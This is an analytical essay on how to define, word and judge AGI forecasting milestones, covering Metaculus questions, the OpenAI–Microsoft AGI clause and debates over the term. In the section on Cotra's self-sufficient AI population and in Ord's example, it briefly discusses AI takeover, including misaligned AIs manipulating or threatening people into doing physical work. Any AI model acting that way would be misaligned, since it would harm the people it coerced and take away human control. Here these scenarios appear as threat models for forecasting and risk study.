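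So far the wider economy looks much more normal. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). If investors expected AI to make the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, real rates should be close to 10 per cent. He told Roytburg that they are far below that. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes only some of the rise to spending on AI. He also cited a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term interest rates on US government debt fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. Investors could be wrong, and may have been slow to notice what AI can do, but their behaviour is evidence against the idea that explosive economic growth has already begun.

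Suppose, however, that AI transforms scientific research in 2028 but still costs too much and makes too many mistakes to qualify as strong AGI. It would be more honest to conclude that the world changed without strong AGI than to loosen the definition to fit. The words "something like" in the definition would make loosening it easy, but the first point of agreement could then never be wrong, because people could call AI strong AGI whenever it stopped being normal.

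The definition would then be as useful as before for judging whether AI can replace people at nearly everything, but it would be a poor warning of anything that can happen earlier. A government that waited for AI to meet every part of the definition before preparing for AI-run cyberattacks would be waiting for abilities an attacker doesn't need, such as keeping a job for six months, managing a team and undercutting an accountant's fees.

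## How to word a milestone, and whether to keep the word AGI

A forecast can be scored only if someone can tell whether its milestone has happened. That requires an observable event, a judge to decide whether it has occurred, and a rule for borderline cases. The milestone also needs to be closely related to the reason people wanted the forecast, such as the risk of losing their jobs or of losing control of AI.

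The first three are easy to get if we give up the fourth. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. Anyone could check, and the question resolved "no". But we learn very little about GPT-5 from the answer, because it depends on what a company chose to announce. Even a simple question like this can need a rule for borderline cases. If Metaculus had asked the same thing about GPT-6 Astra, someone would have had to decide whether Brockman's remarks at the launch counted as a claim.

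The philosopher Toby Ord makes the opposite choice. He cares about the point at which AI causes dramatic changes to civilisation. For example, AI might be able to take over from humanity if misaligned, have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or have doubled the global rate of technological progress. A critic replied that nobody knows how to tell when AI "could" take over, and that people would argue about it for years, as they have about AGI. It is also hard to tell whether someone is permanently unemployable or just unemployed.

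Ord agreed that his examples were vague, but said he knew of no precise definition that would help him find out how long people have to solve problems like alignment. He could forecast when AI will be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, but he would then need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline for solving those problems. He might also spend most of his effort on the last 1 per cent of jobs, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to danger.

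To illustrate the second forecast with invented numbers, suppose we think there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 99 per cent of remote jobs by 2035. We also put the chance of an AI takeover by then at 50 per cent if AI reaches that milestone and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of takeover is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. Someone who agrees with us about jobs but replaces the 50 per cent with 80 gets 52 per cent, so we would still disagree by 18 percentage points about the chance of takeover.

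*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, from a group of forecasters, considers as a compromise the first year in which the world uses over 30 per cent more energy than in any earlier year. Statisticians already collect the figures, and a jump that large would be hard to explain without something like transformative AI. But economic effects will probably come after the most advanced abilities, which may pose the greatest risk.

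A precise test also gives companies a target. As AI Snake Oil points out, defining AGI by exam questions encourages developers to build systems that beat the exam without necessarily being useful. A test that tracks real ability when someone writes a forecasting question may therefore track it poorly by the time the question resolves.

Relying on a judge can also cause problems. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the person who creates a question usually decides the answer. The creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, so traders had to discuss whether to copy another market's result. Another Manifold question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, required "industry experts" to agree that the milestone had happened. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased, and wanted a scientific test instead.

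The wording also has to cover the test conditions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a prediction that AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The AI could have no special training for the game, and the software around it could give no more help than an existing public set-up did. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time, taking about 112,000 steps. Whether that is as good as a ten-year-old depends on whether we count steps, hours or simply finishing, so someone still has to judge the result, even with wording this careful.

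### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus hosts the best-known attempts to turn AGI into questions that somebody can settle. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a version of the Turing test
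- score at least 90 per cent on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

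The system also has to be "unified", so four specialised programs in one package don't count. For example, the system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT question.

A harder question followed in August 2020. For Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), one system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and are trying to unmask it
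- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when somebody gives it suitable robotic equipment
- score at least 75 per cent in every subject of a broad academic exam called MMLU, and 90 per cent on average
- solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The first two figures in the table come from Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and the others from Metaculus. Each is the community's median at the time.

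| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet asked |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open at the last of these dates. The forecasters were far from certain. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the first general AI.

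In the first column, Metaculus put weakly general AI two years away in December 2024, in October 2025 and again in June 2026. The predicted date moved back by 18 months over those 18 months, even though AI improved enormously in that time.

The wording probably explains much of this. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met three of the four conditions, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The question requires a single model to meet all the conditions, though a newer model could presumably do those three. The forecast therefore came to depend largely on whether anyone would get a general system to learn a 1984 video game and publish the result. One trader in Manifold's "weak AGI" market bet against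 it because of "Montezuma's revenge" and the "unified system" requirement, neither of which has much to do with whether AI can replace an office worker.

Some of the other conditions are also awkward to judge. Companies rarely disclose how many SAT exams are in their training data. A judge in a Turing test can often identify a chatbot by asking it to do something its maker forbids, but its refusal shows only that it has rules, not that it lacks ability.

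One big advantage of the fixed wording is that nobody can raise the standard of a Metaculus question later. Scientific American describes how people raise the standard for humanlike intelligence each time AI reaches it, and notes that GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test in 2025 "barely made the news". But the fixed wording also keeps what people in 2020 guessed would be difficult, and they guessed wrong about the order, since conversation and exams came first and an old video game was left until last.

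The questions' nicknames add to the confusion. The title *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* uses "weak AGI" for the first question and "AGI" for the second. Others call the second "strong AGI", as in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Traders in that market gave a 76 per cent chance that its creator won't consider the first system to meet the conditions to be AGI. Very little play money was at stake, so the figure doesn't mean much, but the worry is reasonable.

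Metaculus' "strong AGI" is a different milestone from humans in the cloud. It doesn't require a system to learn a job, work alone for months, coordinate with others or cost less than a person, and most of its tests compare the system with ordinary people or a fixed score. It does require robotics, which the joint essay's definition probably doesn't. Neither milestone implies the other, but they are easy to confuse because Metaculus' latest median is in 2030, the year Kokotajlo gave for strong AGI in the joint essay.

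Mistakes like this can spread to other forecasts. Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take after weak AGI (the median is about 28 months), and what employment and economic growth will be five years after AGI. If an unimpressive system counts as AGI because it finished a video game and passed an exam, these forecasts may be about the wrong years.

A subjective question avoids some of these problems. *Forecasting AGI* finds a Manifold market's question more subjective than the Metaculus one but closer to a real definition of AGI. The market defined AGI as being able, in theory, to "perform any intellectual task that a human being can", including planning and learning from experience. That assessment seems right, but the subjectivity also makes the Manifold question harder to judge. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a system met that definition, though they would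 probably agree about whether it had explored all 24 rooms.

### AI that could survive without people

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone whose importance is obvious. This population consists of AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they need. If every human suddenly died, the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely.

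This would take much more than writing good software. To keep running, the AIs would have to use robots to repair the power grid and their data centres. To grow, they would have to mine pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution from their own industry, and they might have to protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects they would eventually need science and technology far beyond today's.

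Cotra chose a self-sufficient AI population as her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that aren't yet self-sufficient can't kill everyone and survive. But AIs might take control earlier and still depend on people for physical work, perhaps manipulating or threatening them into doing it. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions.

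The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run every power station through robots while people still did the work. If those people all died, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots in time to keep the grid running. Cotra calls this dependence "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, because automation would be faster and cheaper. If someone expects otherwise, she wants their forecast to show it.

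A single question about when a self-sufficient AI population will exist would show that two forecasters disagree, but not why. Suppose Erin expects one in 2034 and Frank expects one in 2060. Frank may think that AI won't have the ability to sustain itself until 2058. Or he may agree with Erin that it will have the ability by 2032, but think that owners of mines and power stations will take another 28 years to hand them over. A second question, about ability alone, would show which of these Frank believes.

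At the start of 2026, Cotra estimated that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find this view absurd. This is a good argument for her milestone, because people who agree with her forecast must share a fairly radical view of the future, while people who agree that "AGI is here" can have completely different expectations about the next decade.

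It is much harder to tell whether the milestone has been reached, because it describes an imaginary situation, as the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder does. Nobody will remove every human to see what happens. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help occasionally, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

Smaller tests could provide evidence. For example, a company could have AIs run a chip factory and its power supply for six months with no people on site and no instructions from outside. The result would be observable, and a failure would be informative. Success would not show whether the AIs could replace the factory's most complicated machines when they wore out, which may well be the hardest part.

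### A definition with a price

When OpenAI and Microsoft began their partnership in 2019, OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights wouldn't cover it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of this clause from 2019 to 2026.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter definition of AGI is not exact enough for a contract. A contract also needs to say who decides whether AGI has been reached. Until October 2025 that was OpenAI's own board, which could have ended some of Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, even though nobody knew how to test whether the definition had been met. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that industry watchers thought this left Microsoft dependent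 on OpenAI's definitions and decisions.

In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had agreed on a profit figure for AGI the year before. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. That looked distant, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

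This definition deserves the mockery it has received as a description of AI, but it makes more sense as a contract term. Microsoft presumably cared more about getting its money back than about whether a machine was intelligent, and this wording protected its rights until OpenAI could provide the return. The definition has a weakness as a test, though, because it requires only the *ability* to generate $100 billion. OpenAI could have argued that a new model was able to earn that much, and Microsoft that it wasn't, years before either could prove it.

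The companies changed the judge in October 2025. Under the new terms, as OpenAI (2025) described them, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's answer:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
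- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer that technology to software developers, would last until AGI.

Suppose the revenue share came to $5 billion a year. If the panel verified AGI at the start of 2028 instead of the start of 2030, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion less, so both companies would have had good reason to dispute the meaning of "most". Scientific American asked how the experts would decide, but the published terms didn't specify this. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contract's definition and process were unchanged.

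Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone.

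A calendar date is the easiest milestone to judge, but replacing AGI with one meant giving up a restriction that had kept AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence, in line with OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI and Microsoft had already given up most of that restriction in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to cover models built after AGI. The 2026 licence terms would be the same for a slightly better chatbot and for a model that could do nearly every job in the world.

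### Turning strong AGI into a question

The definition of strong AGI is too vague for a forecasting site because it doesn't specify which tasks count, who the top humans are, or how many exceptions "virtually" allows. Here is one way to fill the gaps.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI system pass this test before 1 January 2031? |
| Tasks | 200 types of remote work, which the judges draw at random from a published list after a company submits its system. Of these, 160 take up to a week. The other 40 are three-month jobs in unfamiliar organisations, and ten of the 40 need a team of five. |
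| Comparison group | For each task, three people (or three teams) from the top tenth of the occupation, using only software that was on sale by 1 January 2027 |
| Passing a task | Graders who see only the results rate the AI's work at least as highly as the middle one of the three human results. The AI also costs less and spends less time working. |
| Passing the test | 190 of the 200 tasks |
| Judge | Three people with no financial interest in AI, whom the forecasting site names in advance, with substitutes. The majority decides. |
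| Borderline cases | If the graders can't agree, the AI fails the task. It also fails if it needs more help than a new employee would. |

Most of these choices address problems in earlier definitions. The three-month jobs test whether the system can learn, and the team jobs test whether copies can coordinate. The limit on software stops the experts from handing their work to the AI they are competing with. The company has to submit the model together with the software around it because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied so much between set-ups.

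The tasks shouldn't all have answers that a computer can check. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected the model to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A random sample of all remote work would include many open-ended tasks, such as calming an angry client or deciding which of two projects to cancel.

The AI Futures Project uses the 95 per cent threshold for TED-AI. A different threshold would be just as defensible, but forecasters need to know which one applies.

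The test would be expensive. For each of the 30 long individual jobs, three people would work three months each, which adds up to 22.5 years of work. The ten team jobs would take another 37.5 years. At $400,000 a year for top professionals, those 60 years would cost $24 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a forecasting site couldn't, and whoever paid might want some influence over the result.

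Even with this much detail, the question could resolve wrongly in either direction.

The question could resolve "yes" by luck. Suppose a system can do 93 per cent of all types of remote work, which is below the threshold. In a random sample of 200, it would fail 14 on average, but it has about a 17 per cent chance of failing ten or fewer and passing the test. If six companies each submit a system this good and the judges draw new tasks each time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83⁶, or about two in three. The site would then announce strong AGI although no system had met the standard.

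A second test with new tasks would help a lot. The chance that any of the six would pass both tests is only about 15 per cent, while a system that could do 97 per cent of the work would still pass both about nine times in ten. But a second test could cost another $24 million and would delay the result by at least three months.

The question could also resolve "no" because of secrecy. Suppose a company finishes a system in 2029 that would pass. It uses the system for its own research and doesn't submit it, perhaps to keep it secret from competitors or governments. On 1 January 2031 the question resolves "no", although strong AGI has existed for more than a year.

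Metaculus avoids this error by asking when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Adding the same words here would make the "no" correct, but no more useful to a government that wanted to know whether such a system existed. Inspectors with access to companies' unreleased models would be a better solution, but a forecasting site can't send them.

### The arguments about the word

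A forecasting site can define a milestone with a page of conditions, but that is too long for conversation, and many people now doubt that the term "AGI" is useful either. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When people began using the term in the early 2000s, each AI system could do only one thing, such as detecting credit card fraud. All the definitions of AGI were far away in roughly the same direction, so pointing at the cloud was helpful. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others, so two people who hear "AGI" may imagine completely different things.

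The vagueness of "AGI" might never have mattered if AI had improved evenly. A machine that progressed from a schoolchild's level to a graduate's in every subject at once would have met most definitions at about the same time. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, it may meet some definitions years before others. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but worse than people at most things.

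Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, similarly compares AGI to a region that is a clear destination from far away but becomes vague close up. On this view, the word now seems vague partly because AI has progressed, and people who used it 20 years ago weren't confused.

Toner suggests replacing "AGI" with different terms depending on why people use it. For people who use it to predict a sudden change, Toner suggests naming what they think will cause the change. For example, fully automated AI research might cause an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people might cause massive job losses. Self-sufficient AI and conscious AI would matter for other reasons. Other people say "AGI" only to mean that AI still has a long way to go. They could say that directly, or say "superintelligence", which Toner thinks is still far enough away to serve that purpose.

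The last suggestion may not work for long, because one of Toner's readers had already noticed misleading definitions of superintelligence and expected the word to become as unclear as AGI. The replacements for sudden change are better, but some need as much defining as AGI does. For example, anyone who predicts AI "as adaptable as humans" still has to say which humans, and whether a system that needs a thousand times as much practice counts.

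In correspondence with Milan, which Milan published, Andrew Conner goes further and compares AGI to an "artificial general machine" that someone might have imagined in the 19th century. Machines are now far better than people at digging holes, dishwashers mainly save time, and people still do most of the work of making clothes. Conner thinks it is meaningless to ask when machines overtook humans at "mechanical tasks", and that the same is true of AGI.

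The comparison is a good objection to a milestone without a threshold, but not to strong AGI, because we can describe a date on which machines become better than people at *nearly every* mechanical task, even though it hasn't come. Conner also calls it meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, and adds only that we may not notice the day it becomes true.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the milestone as well as the word. In AI Snake Oil they compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had worked and it immediately affected the war. They expect AGI to have neither property. If a company declares that it has built AGI, they argue, businesses and governments have no reason to act differently.

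Their first condition is reasonable, but the second is too strict, because a milestone can be worth forecasting even if it has no immediate effect. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Few people saw it and it changed nothing outside the project, but it was very good evidence that a bomb was possible. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept milestones of this kind, since they want early warning of AI that can repeatedly improve itself, but they don't think any definition of AGI provides that warning.

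Toner would mostly retire the word AGI, but Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, wants a new term for part of what it covers. He uses "strong AGI" for AI at or above human level that pursues its own goals, keeps learning, and may change its beliefs and values as it learns. Some people put the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence below 1 per cent and others put it above 99 per cent. Herd thinks one reason is that the first group imagines a tool while the second imagines something like a new intelligent species. His definition gives "strong AGI" another meaning, since the joint essay's version must work autonomously but could do so entirely on goals that people give it.

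None of Herd's candidate terms has caught on. He considered "parahuman AGI", "sapient AI" and several others, found faults in all of them, and eventually preferred "superhuman entities". One reader suggested listing each system's features instead of naming a type. The reply was that spelling everything out in every discussion is the opposite of having generally understood terms.

Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term's vagueness helps the people who promote it. In their view, executives can use it to promise abundance without committing to anything specific, and can attract billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. They also argue that the promise of AGI has helped justify the Stargate data centre project and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. They recommend that when someone talks about AGI, we ask which social or political problems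 that person wants to cover up.

Who benefits from an announcement of AGI matters, especially when the person making it sells the chips. But people's interests differ. Under the October 2025 contract, Microsoft stood to gain if AGI arrived late, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues use the word to warn people. The machines can also get better even if the word for them is vague and convenient. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That description was already a poor guide to what chatbots could do in 2025, and it is a worse one now that Astra has almost completed a very hard mathematics test.

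*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) agrees that AGI has become a term of hype but proposes a better test, the "Turing-AGI Test". This attempt to repair the word has the same problem as Metaculus' questions, because people can still mean different things by "AGI" even when a good test shows whether a system passed.

Replacing the word "AGI" would cause two problems. If OpenAI stopped using the term, it would be even less clear when its promise to help a competitor applied. Researchers would also find it harder to compare new forecasts with old ones, though this matters less because many of the old forecasts didn't define AGI and were never comparable.

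A bigger loss from dropping the word AGI would be having no name for AI that can do nearly everything. Toner's specific milestones are better for forecasting a specific change, and anyone worried about AI-run cyberattacks should forecast those directly. But some consequences depend on the whole range of abilities. For example, the joint essay's argument that displaced workers couldn't simply change jobs depends on AI being better at the new work too. Neither automated AI research nor a self-sufficient chip industry implies that.

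"AGI" on its own no longer identifies that kind of AI, and it seems sensible to stop using it in forecasts, contracts and laws. It does little harm in the name of a conference or a description of what a company hopes to build. "Strong AGI" can still identify that kind of AI if the writer defines it each time, as the six writers did in one parenthesis. Naming the comparison group and the share of tasks takes perhaps two more lines, and readers who disagree about the date then at least know which event is being forecast.
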